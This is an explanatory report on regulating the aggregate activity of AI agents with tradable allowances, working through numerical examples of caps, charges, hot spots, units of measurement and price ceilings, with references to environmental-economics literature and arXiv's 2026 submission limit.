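# Cap-and-trade allowances for the aggregate activity of AI agents

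## How a cap with tradable allowances works

Cap and trade is a way to regulate activities that do harm mainly in the aggregate. A regulator limits the total amount of an activity in a given period, divides that total into allowances, and lets the holders buy and sell them. Governments have used the method mostly against air pollution and overfishing. This report is about applying it to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task, act on it and check the outcome in a loop, often with nobody watching each step. One agent looking up a record in a public database does almost no harm, but ten million doing so in the same hour can put the database out of service. Proposals from 2026 would place similar caps on AI compute and robots.

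In 2026, arXiv, the free repository where researchers post papers before journals publish them, experienced something close to an overload of this sort. Volunteer moderators check its submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of a new rule, reported 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, roughly one for every four or five papers. AI tools had put in doubt the practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told the press that a fairly small share of authors was sending a large number of poor papers, and that other people's work could wait days or weeks as a result (Gault, 2026).

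On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, with at most three in process at once, and called the rule a stopgap. It received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

One month of data can't show whether the rule helped, because October's total might have been even higher without it. Submissions can still rise under the rule because a limit of two papers per person caps the total at twice the number of submitters, and arXiv doesn't limit how many people submit. All of October's papers could have come from as few as 21,076 people submitting two each. The rule also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to co-authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by having different members submit. A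 limit per agent would be even looser, because starting another agent is far easier than recruiting another co-author.

Economists would call the moderators' lost hours and the other authors' delays an externality. Krier and Montgomery, in *Resource Allocation, Information Cost and the Form of Government Intervention*, describe an externality as a case where one person's economic activity affects another's well-being without any market transaction between them. The author of a thin paper pays nothing for the moderator's time and so has no reason to economise on it.

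AI agents that draw on a shared service are in the same position. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a team of agents with a fixed daily pool of credits for calling an outside service. Each agent calls the service whenever that helps its own task, so the credits run out well before the daily reset and every task stalls, including those of agents that used little. Voluntary restraint does not help much, they argue, because an organisation that configures its agents to hold back soon loses out to organisations that do not. The controls they list include pricing, quotas and rationing, applied by whoever runs the shared system. A cap with tradable allowances combines a quota on total use with a price for that use.

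### One compliance period from start to finish

An operator is the person or firm that runs AI agents and must hold allowances for the agents' activity. Suppose three operators, A, B and C, run agents that consult a public registry. Each wants to send 40 million requests a day, 120 million in all, but the registry can serve only 90 million without trouble.

Cutting back costs the operators money, because their agents leave tasks undone or work from stale data. Each operator will drop its least valuable requests first, so its marginal cost of cutting, which is what it loses by giving up one more unit of activity, rises with each cut. Suppose that cutting the q-th million requests costs A about q thousand dollars, B about 2q thousand and C about 6q thousand. These costs might differ because A's agents send many requests they could do without, while C's business depends on nearly all of its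 requests.

The regulator first sets the cap, which limits the total activity of all covered agents in a period. In this example, the cap is 90 million requests a day. The compliance period is the time over which the regulator counts activity and operators must submit matching allowances. The example uses a one-day period for simplicity, whereas the American programme for sulphur dioxide, the pollutant behind acid rain, has an annual cap.

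Next the regulator issues 90 million allowances, each a right to send one request. It could auction them, but in this example it gives each operator 30 million for free.

If nobody could trade, each operator would now have to cut 10 million requests. At that point one more million would cost A about 10 thousand dollars, B 20 thousand and C 60 thousand. That gap is the reason to trade. C would gladly pay A 30 thousand dollars for a million allowances, and A would gladly cut another million requests to free them up. Trades of this kind go on until the marginal costs are equal and no profitable exchange remains. At a price of p thousand dollars per million, A cuts p million requests, B cuts p/2 and C cuts p/6, and the cuts must add up to the 30 million by which demand exceeds the cap:

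p + p/2 + p/6 = 30, which gives p = 18.

So A cuts 18 million requests, B cuts 9 million and C cuts 3 million, at a price of $18,000 per million, or 1.8 cents a request. Each operator's total cost is the area under its marginal cost line. In thousands of dollars, a cut of q million requests costs A q²/2, B q² and C 3q².

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests cut (millions) | 18 | 9 | 3 | 30 |
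| Requests sent (millions) | 22 | 31 | 37 | 90 |
| Allowances traded (millions) | sells 8 | buys 1 | buys 7 | |
| Cost of cutting (thousand dollars) | 162 | 81 | 27 | 270 |
| Paid for allowances (thousand dollars) | −144 | 18 | 126 | 0 |
| Net cost (thousand dollars) | 18 | 99 | 153 | 270 |
| Cost with equal cuts and no trading (thousand dollars) | 50 | 100 | 300 | 450 |

The registry receives 90 million requests either way. The operators' combined cost is $270,000 a day with trading and $450,000 with equal cuts. All three operators are better off with trading, though B only slightly.

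The regulator did not need to know anybody's costs to get this result. Weisbach (2023) illustrates this in *Regulatory Trading* with two polluters, one of which can reduce its emissions more cheaply. A government with full information would order that plant to do more. Governments seldom have that information, since it depends on details that only the people running each plant know, and the law may also require governments to treat similar firms alike. If the government gives both plants equal allowances and lets them trade, they divide the reductions as a fully informed government would have.

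Trading saves more when the operators' costs differ more. If all three had B's costs, equal cuts would be the cheapest arrangement and nobody would trade. The 40 per cent saving in the example comes from numbers chosen to show the mechanism, and real savings can be much smaller. Weisbach cites an estimate that trading between carmakers could lower the cost of complying with American fuel-economy rules by 7 to 16 per cent.

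Most trading happens on the secondary market, where holders sell each other allowances that the regulator has already issued. In the European Union's carbon scheme, which covers about eleven thousand sources, anyone can look up the price on a website, and a firm deciding whether to trade need only compare it with its own cost of cutting emissions. Some schemes also let outsiders buy allowances. Environmental groups have bought American sulphur allowances to retire them unused, which lowers emissions below the cap.

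The regulator measures the operators' activity while they trade. *The Tradable-Permits Approach to Protecting the Commons* (Tietenberg, 2003) reports that the sulphur programme required every covered utility to install continuous monitors at its own expense. A registry that requires an account key with each request could count requests from its own logs if it knew which operator was behind each key. Measurement matters more once allowances have a price, because every million requests C hides from the count saves it 18 thousand dollars. Tietenberg observes that the profitability of tradable permits raises the incomes of those who follow the rules but also the incentive to break them. In the Dutch cutter fishery before 1988, boats kept racing for fish despite transferable quotas because enforcement was inadequate.

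When the period closes, operators surrender allowances, which means they hand them back to the regulator to cover their activity in that period. A surrenders 22 million, B 31 million and C 37 million, and the regulator cancels them. An operator that has too few allowances pays a penalty.

Whether the cap holds depends on the form of the penalty. If the only sanction were a fine of 15 thousand dollars per million uncovered requests, no operator would pay 18 thousand for allowances, and each would cut only until a further cut cost more than 15 thousand. A would cut 15 million, B 7.5 million and C 2.5 million, and the registry would receive 95 million requests. A fine below the market price therefore works as a fee for exceeding the cap. The sulphur programme dealt with this by making violators pay a substantial fine and also forfeit enough future allowances to make up for the excess. Tietenberg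 credits the combination of monitors and stringent penalties for full compliance. He also warns against simply making penalties more severe, because regulators may be reluctant to impose a ruinous penalty and firms will appeal it.

Forfeiture restores the total only over time, so it suits harms that build up slowly better than harms that happen at once. Lakes acidify as sulphur accumulates over years, so a smaller allocation next year makes up for much of an excess this year. But if too much traffic crashes a registry on Monday, reducing traffic on Tuesday does little to make up for the outage.

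### Taxes, fixed quotas and credits

Three other policies resemble cap and trade closely enough to cause confusion.

A tax sets the price of the activity and lets the operators choose the quantity. If the regulator charged 18 thousand dollars per million requests, A, B and C would cut 18, 9 and 3 million requests, as they do under the cap, because each would keep cutting until a further cut cost more than the charge. The tax and the cap have different effects if the regulator misjudges the costs. Suppose agents become more useful, so that the marginal cost of every cut doubles, while each operator would still send 40 million requests without a tax or cap. Under the tax, total cuts fall by half, to 15 million, and the registry receives 105 million requests. Under the cap, it still receives 90 million, but the price of allowances rises to 36 thousand dollars per million.

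An untradable quota gives each actor a share that it must use or lose. If the regulator divides 90 million requests equally among three operators and forbids trading, the total stays at 90 million, but the operators pay the same 450 thousand dollars as in the equal-cuts case. If a fourth operator arrives, the regulator either gives it 30 million requests, which raises the permitted total to 120 million, or cuts the other three operators' shares. arXiv's rule is a quota whose total grows with each newcomer. Under a cap with tradable allowances, the fourth operator can buy allowances from the existing holders, and the total does not change.

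Cap and trade is most easily confused with a credit scheme that has no fixed total. American fuel-economy rules, for example, require a carmaker's fleet to reach a certain number of miles per gallon, and makers that beat the standard can sell the surplus to makers that miss it. Weisbach treats such performance standards as a separate family of trading systems, which includes China's carbon market. A version for agents might allow three registry requests per completed task. Operators whose agents used fewer would earn credits and sell them to operators whose agents used more, and the trading would lower costs much as it does under a cap. But the total number of permitted requests would rise with the number of tasks. If tasks grew from 30 million a day to 40 million, permitted requests would grow from 90 million to 120 million, and the registry would fail even though every operator had complied.

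### Who receives the allowances first

The theory goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if rights are clearly defined and bargaining costs nothing, the affected parties will bargain their way to an efficient use of a resource, whoever holds the rights at the start. John Dales turned this idea into a policy in his 1968 book *Pollution, Property and Prices*. The government would set a total quota of waste for each waterway and create a market in rights to discharge it. Weisbach also credits Thomas Crocker, who wrote on air pollution in 1966. Economists soon proved that such a market and a uniform tax could each reach a target at the lowest cost. The history *Efficiency without optimality* credits William Baumol and Wallace Oates with the proof for the tax in 1971 and David Montgomery with the proof for permits in 1972.

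*Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972) starts from Kenneth Arrow's observation that creating a market for each harm one party does to another could, in principle, correct externalities. But each market would have only one buyer and one seller, so nothing would push them towards a competitive price. A common licence that many polluters need and any of them can sell avoids this problem.

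Montgomery proved that under certain assumptions the market for licences settles at the cheapest way of meeting the target, and that it does so however the regulator first hands the licences out. The reasoning is short in the simple case of a single cap. Write eᵢ for the number of requests operator i sends, aᵢ for the allowances it received at the start, p for the price, and cᵢ(eᵢ) for what it loses by sending only eᵢ. The operator picks eᵢ to make

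cᵢ(eᵢ) + p(eᵢ − aᵢ)

as small as possible. The second term is its bill for extra allowances, or its income if it sells some. The initial holding enters only through the fixed sum p·aᵢ, which does not change with the number of requests, so it has no bearing on the best choice. The operator cuts until its marginal cost of cutting equals p. Everyone faces the same p, so everyone's marginal cost is the same, which is also the condition for the lowest total cost. The price moves until the requests add up to the cap.

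Suppose the regulator gave all 90 million allowances to A. A would like to send 40 million requests, but it would still send only 22 million, because each million allowances it uses is a million it cannot sell for 18 thousand dollars. It would sell the other 68 million for 1,224 thousand dollars. B would still send 31 million requests and C 37 million. But A would now make a net gain of 1,062 thousand dollars a day, while B's cost would rise from 99 thousand to 639 thousand and C's from 153 thousand to 693 thousand. The theorem covers who uses the registry, not whether the division of wealth is fair.

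Tietenberg calls the potential significance of the result huge, because it lets a regulator distribute allowances to promote equity or win political support without raising the scheme's total cost. In Alaska's fisheries, for instance, some of the quota went to communities to protect local interests.

The proof requires a competitive market, in which no operator is large enough to move the price by trading. Trading must also cost nothing, or allowances may not reach the operators that value them most. Finally, the regulator must count requests accurately, since an operator has no reason to buy allowances for requests it can hide. A market of three operators is hardly competitive, and actual schemes fall short of all three conditions to some degree. These shortfalls affect how allowances should be distributed and the risk of hoarding.

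The result also depends on the kind of licence. Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg (1983) explain in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits* that Montgomery analysed two systems. A "pollution license" permits a certain addition to the concentration of a pollutant at a given place, so a factory whose smoke drifts over five places needs licences for all five. With these licences, the result holds whatever the initial allocation. An "emission license" permits a factory to emit a certain quantity, wherever the smoke ends up. Montgomery allowed trades in emission licences only if they didn't worsen the air anywhere, and under that rule many initial allocations lead to a needlessly expensive outcome. Krupnick and his co-authors showed that the result holds under a looser rule, which forbids a trade only if it would break the air-quality standard somewhere.

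When a cap covers a single registry, it makes no difference which agent sends a request, because every request joins the same queue and adds the same load. If one cap covers ten registries and agents may spend their allowances on any of them, they can bring one down even when the total would be safe if spread evenly. Weisbach lists five conditions under which trading works well, the first being that the harm is well mixed, so that it doesn't matter who causes it or where. The activity should also be measurable, the costs of cutting it should vary widely, the market should have plenty of buyers and sellers, and people should have no strong moral objection to the trade. He judges that carbon dioxide meets all five. Whether AI agents' activity meets the conditions on mixing and measurement depends on which unit of activity the regulator counts.

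## What one allowance should permit

The example in the previous section counted requests, because too many requests overload a registry. A regulator could instead count agents, tokens, computing operations, electricity, or the chips and robots that operators have installed. Measuring use at the machine captures everything an operator does with it, but is often a poor guide to the harm. The regulator can gauge harm better by counting where it occurs, but will miss harm in places where nobody is counting.

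### Agents

The simplest rule would require one allowance for each agent, but nobody has a settled way to tell where one agent ends and another begins. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and works with a cluster of small, cheap agents that probe the router. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, since they started out identical, or as eighteen, since each has its own task and memory.

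Agents also change over time. An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions and memory in turn until nothing of the original is left. An agent may exist for minutes or for years. Arbel and his co-authors mention a model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task, so its operator might need 1 allowance or as many as 101, depending on whether each sub-agent counts separately.

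Even with an agreed definition of an agent, requiring one allowance per agent would track harm badly. One agent that sends a million requests a day puts as much load on a registry as a thousand agents that each send a thousand, but it would need only one allowance instead of a thousand.

A regulator can cap requests without counting agents. Arbel and colleagues separate "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into distinct and lasting agents. Thick identity matters for their aim of holding AIs themselves liable. A cap needs only thin identity, because the regulator only has to know which operator was behind each request.

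Limiting what each agent may do is a different policy from capping the total activity of all agents. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues its goals. Developers would read these properties from the model's internal activity and adjust them with "agency sliders". Regulators could then set limits on agency for particular industries, and a ceiling above which nobody may develop or deploy a system. The method still needs testing on real agents.

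A per-agent ceiling might keep a dangerous agent out of use, but ten million agents that each stay below it could still flood a registry. A cap on the total could prevent the flood, but it would permit a single reckless agent whose operator holds enough allowances. Agency scores would not work as the unit of a cap, since there is no reason to think ten agents scoring 0.1 do as much harm as one scoring 1.

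### Actions and requests

If an allowance permits a set number of requests, the service that receives them can count them, and their number is close to a direct measure of the harm from overload. But the allowance would not cover services that have not joined the scheme, or kinds of action that the regulator did not think to list.

Requests also differ in size, since looking up one record takes a registry far less work than searching all of them. Weisbach discusses the same difficulty with a proposed tax on collecting personal data, which would require deciding whether buying a soft toy is as large a "unit of data" as a web search on an intimate subject. The remedy is a table of multipliers relative to a base unit. A registry could measure its workload and rule that a full search uses up, say, twenty allowances. Weisbach thinks the measurement problems may be too large to overcome for personal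 data, because the harm depends on later uses that nobody can foresee. A cap on everything agents do, from phone calls to court filings, would face much the same problem.

### Tokens and computing operations

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Companies that sell access to models already count tokens for billing. An operator that runs a model on its own machines would have to report its own count.

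Token counts are a loose guide even to how much work an agent gets done. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2025 on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, the run that used the most tokens on a problem used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. Runs that used more tokens were not reliably more accurate, and they involved more reopening and re-editing of the same files. On the same tasks, two of the models used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens than another model. When asked to predict their own token use, the models guessed too low, and their predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best. An operator would therefore struggle to predict how many allowances a job needed.

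One advantage of defining an allowance in computing operations, the individual calculations that chips perform, is that every agent needs them, whichever model it runs on. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that counting computations avoids having to decide which systems are distinct individuals, but that the result depends heavily on estimates of how fully the hardware is used. A data-centre owner could measure that use directly.

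Most existing rules about compute apply to training, the one-off process of creating a model. Agents' activity uses inference, the computing needed each time a model responds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that one response takes far less computing than training, but that all the responses from a widely used model can together take several orders of magnitude more. Developers rarely publish data on inference, so a regulator would have to require them to disclose it.

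The article treats training compute as a filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, because it is an imperfect measure of risk. Some dangerous systems need little of it. When researchers repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Algorithms also become more efficient, which by one estimate the article cites has the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If inference improved at that rate, a fixed cap on computing would permit four times as much activity after eighteen months.

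The amount of computing an agent uses is a poor measure of the harm it can do, even on a single day. Bai and colleagues found that an agent's coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a reasoning problem answered in one go. Suppose one allowance permits the computing for one average coding task, with tokens on a single model as a rough measure of computing. If drafting a complaint takes as much computing as one of those chats, and drafting a comment on a planned regulation takes as much as one of those single answers, the same allowance would permit about 1,200 complaints or 3,500 comments.

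| What an operator does with one compute allowance | Actions that reach other people |
|---|---|
| An agent repairs a program and submits the change for review | 1 |
| A model drafts complaints to an ombudsman | 1,200 |
| A model drafts comments on a planned regulation | 3,500 |
| An agent writes a script that sends a registry 10 requests a second for a day | 864,000 |

Once an agent has written a script, the script can run without the model on an ordinary processor, which a cap on AI computing would probably not cover.

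Trading can make this gap worse. If the software firm in the first row sells its allowance to the operator in the third, total computing stays the same, but officials get 3,500 comments to read in place of one change for a programmer to review. American wetlands policy has had a similar problem. Developers who destroy wetland can buy credits for wetland preserved or restored elsewhere. The schemes tend to count acres because they are easy to measure, but acres differ greatly in what they do for flood control or wildlife. Weisbach reports that two legal scholars, Salzman and Ruhl, believe the trade has reduced the services wetlands provide. Neither side in such markets has a reason to care about quality, since the buyer only wants permission to build.

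### Electricity, chips and robots

Electricity companies already meter their customers, though a building's meter does not separate AI from other uses. Electricity is the right unit if the harm is strain on the power grid. For most other harms it is a worse unit than computing, because the energy needed for a given task can fall quickly. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) reported that the typical text prompt to Google's assistant used as much energy as nine seconds of television, 1/33 as much as a year earlier. A fixed electricity allowance would therefore have covered 33 times as many prompts by the end of that year. The figure excludes requests for images and video, so it can't be used to convert electricity into AI use in general.

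A regulator could count chips through sales records and inspections. The number of chips limits how much computing is possible, but that limit rises as chips get faster, and an idle chip needs the same allowance as one that runs all day. Robots are easier to regulate by number because each is a physical object in one place, and the number of delivery robots roughly measures how much they crowd pavements. Proposals from 2026 include permits for robots and permits for compute weighted by risk.

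Requests weighted by workload are the best of these units for an overloaded service. Computing is more useful as a backstop where agents do harm in too many places for anyone to count their actions. The regulator would need to revise a cap on computing as efficiency improves.

### When one source of harm may replace another

Trading is easiest to justify when the harm is well mixed, the first of Weisbach's five conditions. Harm is well mixed if it doesn't depend on which source caused it, even if some victims suffer more than others. Climate change hurts hot and poor countries most, but a tonne of carbon dioxide from Ohio adds as much to it as a tonne from China. Similarly, a slow registry may hurt a house buyer with a deadline more than a researcher, but the harm to each is the same whichever operator's agents slowed it down.

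The rule must also be meant to control a total rather than guarantee something to each person. Weisbach imagines a tradable minimum wage of $15 an hour, under which a firm that pays $20 could sell its surplus to one that pays less than $15. Average pay might still meet the minimum, but no worker would be guaranteed $15. A limit on agents' calls to any one person is such a guarantee, and trading would defeat it because one operator could buy enough allowances to call the same person all day. A cap on agents' calls to a hospital switchboard protects a shared resource, so operators could trade those allowances without harming anyone.

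Some people object that selling permission to do harm makes the harm seem acceptable. Weisbach replies that such attitudes change, and that few people still object to pollution trading for this reason. His reply works for registry lookups, which are innocent individually, but it would not justify allowances for fraud, which the law should forbid at any volume.

These conditions help to explain why American regulators use trading almost everywhere in environmental law and hardly anywhere else, a puzzle that Weisbach set out to solve. The exceptions outside environmental law include taxi licences, liquor licences and airport landing slots. He examined safety, energy efficiency, bank capital, zoning, personal data and the minimum wage, and found several reasons. Environmental rules usually have more at stake, which makes it worth paying to set up and run a market. Of the 42 American rules from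 2004 to 2013 with estimated benefits above $1 billion, the Environmental Protection Agency issued 20 alone and three jointly. In some other fields, harm depends too much on who causes it, or trading conflicts with the purpose of the rule. Workplace safety rules, for example, exist partly because workers can't judge the risks they face. If firms could trade safety credits, workers would also have to find out which firms had bought credits instead of meeting the standard. In other fields, such as energy efficiency, he found no good reason for the lack of trading beyond inertia.

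Caps on agents would have to pass the same tests. A single small registry has too little at stake to justify the cost of a market, and a simple limit per account would probably serve it better. A scheme that covered many registries would spread that cost over more users but would risk creating hot spots.

### Hot spots

A hot spot arises when total activity stays within the cap but is concentrated where it does more harm. Suppose a land registry and a company registry can each serve 90 million requests a day, and without a cap agents would send 120 million to each. Cutting the q-th million requests costs operators about 3q thousand dollars at the land registry and q thousand at the company registry, because operators value land records more.

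The regulator issues 180 million allowances, which operators can use at either registry. At a price of p thousand dollars per million, operators cut p/3 million requests at the land registry and p million at the company registry. The cuts must add up to 60 million:

p/3 + p = 60, which gives p = 45.

| | Land registry | Company registry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (million requests) | 90 | 90 | 180 |
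| Requests cut (millions) | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Requests received (millions) | 105 | 75 | 180 |

Every operator has complied and requests total exactly 180 million, but the land registry fails because it receives 15 million more than it can serve, while the company registry could serve another 15 million.

Regulators sometimes do nothing about hot spots, and this can turn out well. When Congress created the sulphur programme, analysts feared that trading would concentrate acid rain in parts of the East. It didn't, because the Midwestern plants that worried them were old and among the cheapest to replace with cleaner technology, so trading led to cuts where they were most needed. In the registry example, cuts are most expensive where they are most needed, so trading pushes them elsewhere.

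The most reliable remedy is a separate cap for each place. With 90 million allowances for each registry, operators cut 30 million requests at each, and allowances cost $90,000 per million at the land registry and $30,000 per million at the company registry. Cutting costs the operators a combined $1.8 million a day, compared with $1.35 million under the joint cap. The joint cap is $450,000 a day cheaper only if the cost of a failed land registry is left out.

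American air-pollution rules use separate zones too. A 2021 revision of the rule on pollution that drifts across state lines covered 21 states but put only 12 of them in a new trading zone, because pollution from those 12 was pushing states downwind over their air-quality limits. But adding zones leaves fewer buyers and sellers in each market. Zones also work less well when harm crosses their borders, as it would if each company search triggered a lookup in the land registry.

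Activity can also be concentrated in time. A cap of 90 million requests a day averages 3.75 million an hour, but if agents send a third of the day's requests between nine and ten in the morning, the registry receives 30 million in that hour, eight times the average. Saved allowances can cause similar surges in later periods. Separate caps for every hour would prevent this, but ten registries would need 240 markets. A simpler version would use special allowances only for the busiest hours. Weisbach mentions a similar suggestion for pollution, with separate "episode" permits for events such as heat waves.

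Regulators could also use the rule that Krupnick and his co-authors studied, which blocks only trades that would break a limit somewhere. For air pollution, someone has to model the effects of each trade before approving it, and if two trades are safe separately but not together, only the first to apply is approved. A registry can avoid this modelling by measuring its own load and refusing requests once it is full. But an operator that had paid for an allowance might then be unable to use it when needed.

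Trading ratios keep a single market but require more allowances for more harmful activity. A full set for air pollution could need a separate ratio for every pair of polluters, because the effect of a trade depends on both their locations. Each registry needs only one figure, because the harm from a request depends on which registry receives it, not on who sends it.

In the example, the regulator could issue 360 million allowances and require three for each land registry request and one for each company registry request. At a price of $30,000 per million allowances, a million land requests cost $90,000 and a million company requests cost $30,000. Operators cut 30 million requests to each registry, and each then receives exactly 90 million.

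That result depends on the regulator knowing the operators' costs, which a cap was supposed to make unnecessary. Suppose land records become more valuable, so that every cut at the land registry costs twice as much. With the same ratio and the same 360 million allowances, the price rises to 48 thousand dollars. The land registry then receives 96 million requests and the company registry 72 million. Under a joint cap without a ratio, the land registry would receive about 111 million, so the ratio reduces the overload, but the land registry still fails. A service that fails above a fixed load therefore needs its own cap. Ratios are better suited to harm that grows steadily with activity, such as that from nitrogen in Long Island Sound, where regulators have used them.

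## How high to set the cap and when it must be hard

Ideally, a regulator would set the cap where the last million requests do as much harm as operators would lose by giving them up. But regulators have to choose a policy before they know that loss, which changes with the jobs operators give their agents. If they misjudge it, a charge per request will lead to the wrong number of requests, and a cap will lead to the wrong price. Which error does more damage depends mainly on how steeply harm rises with activity.

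### Weitzman's formula

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, compared the best possible charge with the best possible fixed quantity when the regulator is unsure of costs. He framed the problem as the production of something good, such as clean air. For the registry, the good is q, the reduction in requests, in millions below 120 million. B(q) is the benefit of that reduction, meaning the harm it avoids, and C(q) is what it costs the operators. His main result is

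Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

Δ is the expected net benefit of the best charge minus that of the best cap, so the charge is better when Δ is positive. σ² is the variance of marginal cost, meaning the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of what one more million cuts would cost. C″ is the slope of marginal cost. In the registry example it is 0.6 thousand dollars, because a price of 18 thousand dollars per million leads to 30 million cuts. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit. It is negative because the first cuts, made when the registry is most crowded, avoid more harm than later ones, and its size measures how steeply harm rises with activity.

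The denominator is always positive, so the sign of Δ depends on B″ + C″. The charge does better if marginal cost is steeper than marginal harm, and the cap does better if marginal harm is steeper.

Suppose operators are equally likely to want 100 million or 140 million requests a day, so the regulator expects 120 million. If they want 140 million, holding any given total means cutting 20 million more requests than expected, which raises marginal cost by 12 thousand dollars per million, so σ is 12 and σ² is 144. Suppose marginal harm at 90 million requests is 18 thousand dollars per million, which makes 90 million the best cap and 18 thousand dollars per million the best charge. If marginal harm rises by 0.2 thousand dollars with each further million requests, Δ is 80, and the charge is better by $80,000 a day. If it rises by 0.9 thousand dollars, Δ is −60, and the cap is better by $60,000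 a day.

On a busy day, the charge lets operators send 110 million requests, 20 million more than the cap allows, which saves them $480,000. If harm rises slowly, the extra requests do $400,000 of damage, so the charge is better than the cap by $80,000. If harm rises steeply, they do $540,000 of damage, and the charge is worse by $60,000. On quiet days, operators send 20 million fewer requests under the charge than under the cap, and the net differences are the same.

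Steep costs favour a charge because holding a fixed total on a busy day becomes very expensive. But operators with very steep costs hardly change their activity whatever the charge, so the two policies give nearly the same total and Δ shrinks towards zero. Weitzman thought flat costs were the greater danger, because a small mistake in the charge then produces far too much or far too little activity. Operators that run thousands of copies of one agent on similar jobs may have flat costs. If nearly every request is worth about 2 cents to them, a charge of 1.9 cents stops almost none and a charge of 2.1 cents stops almost all.

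Uncertainty about harm doesn't appear in the formula because it affects the cap and the charge equally if it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs. If high costs and high harm tend to occur together, the cap performs better relative to the charge. For example, a wave of bankruptcies might make company records more valuable both to agents and to the lawyers whom agents crowd out. A charge would then admit the most agents on the days when each did the most harm.

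Weitzman also found that charges compare more favorably with fixed individual quotas when there are many producers with unrelated costs, since a uniform charge shifts the cuts to whoever can make them cheaply. Tradable allowances do the same, so charges don't have this advantage over cap and trade.

### Threshold harm

Weitzman's formula treats marginal cost and marginal benefit as straight lines near the target. Threshold harm is small below some level of activity and severe above it, so it has a sharp bend at that level. Weitzman's examples include the pollution level at which a river just becomes unfit for swimming, and a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. In the rescue example, offering airlines a price per flight would be efficient in the usual sense, but too few planes might come.

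Suppose the registry runs smoothly up to 90 million requests a day, slows a little beyond that, and fails above 100 million. When operators want to make 120 million requests, a charge of $18,000 per million reduces the total to 90 million, the same as a cap set at that level. If they want to make 140 million, the charge reduces the total only to 110 million and the registry fails, while the cap still holds it at 90 million and the price of allowances rises to $30,000 per million.

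A charge of $24,000 would have kept the busy day's total to 100 million requests. But on an ordinary day the same charge would leave only 80 million, and operators would lose $210,000 more than under the cap even though the registry was in no danger. Sterner's reasons for preferring permits in such cases include that a tax keeps up the pressure to cut below the threshold and that the right tax is hard to estimate.

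Some economists reject this comparison between taxes and caps. Kaplow (2010), in *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change*, argues that where expected marginal damage rises nonlinearly, the tax should too. For example, the registry could charge $18,000 per million requests up to 90 million, then raise the charge ever more steeply. In an essay on carbon taxes, Weisbach likewise concludes that most claimed differences between taxes and caps, including how they deal with tipping points, come from unjustified assumptions about design. They are right that a constant charge isn't the best one. But an operator can respond to a charge that rises with the total only if it knows the total when it sends a request. If it learns the charge from a bill at the end of the day, the registry may already have failed.

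### Price ceilings and floors

A cap can also be combined with features of a charge. With a price ceiling, the regulator sells extra allowances at a fixed price to anyone who wants them, so the market price can't go higher. With a price floor, it pays operators a fixed sum for each unused allowance, so the price can't go lower. Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed a hybrid with both in 1976. Stranlund (2009), in *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading*, summarises their argument that because a pure tax and a pure permit scheme are both special cases of the hybrid, the best hybrid is at least as efficient as either and usually more so.

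The table compares four policies at different levels of demand for activity. Each cell gives the number of requests the registry receives, in millions, followed by the price per million requests, in thousands of dollars.

| Requests operators want (millions) | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of 18 | 70 at 18 | 90 at 18 | 110 at 18 (outage) | 130 at 18 (outage) |
| Cap of 90 million | 90 at 6 | 90 at 18 | 90 at 30 | 90 at 42 |
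| Cap with a floor of 12 and a ceiling of 24 | 80 at 12 | 90 at 18 | 100 at 24 | 120 at 24 (outage) |
| The same, with at most 10 million extra allowances | 80 at 12 | 90 at 18 | 100 at 24 | 100 at 36 |

When operators want 140 million requests, the ceiling releases 10 million extra allowances and the registry reaches its limit. If operators wanted one million more, the registry would crash. An unlimited ceiling therefore has the same weakness as a charge, but only on busy days. The floor doesn't carry this risk because it can only reduce activity, but it does little good if the registry already works well at 90 million. On the quiet day in the table, the floor costs operators $90,000 in forgone requests.

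The last row limits how many extra allowances the regulator may sell. Stranlund mentions a proposal of this kind for carbon, an "allowance reserve", intended partly to calm environmental groups that feared an unlimited supply of permits. For the registry, the reserve creates a soft cap at 90 million and a hard cap at 100 million, which no price ceiling, borrowing or outside credit can raise. Allowances that operators save from other days can overload the registry too.

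Stranlund derived the best combination of cap and price ceiling for straight-line costs and harm. The regulator should issue fewer allowances than under a pure cap and, if marginal harm rises with activity, set the ceiling above the best pure tax. If harm is steeper, the regulator should issue more allowances and raise the ceiling, so that operators reach it less often. Near a threshold, this reasoning suggests a ceiling that operators would almost never reach.

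Price ceilings became popular in climate policy because one year's carbon emissions add little to the stock already in the atmosphere, so each extra tonne emitted that year does nearly the same harm. Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, estimated that the best worldwide carbon tax would yield a gain of $337 billion and the best permit scheme only $69 billion. The best hybrid did slightly better than the tax. A strict emissions target also did much better with a trigger price of $100 per tonne of carbon than without one. These results are a poor guide for a service that fails within the hour, because the harm from each extra unit of use does not stay nearly constant.

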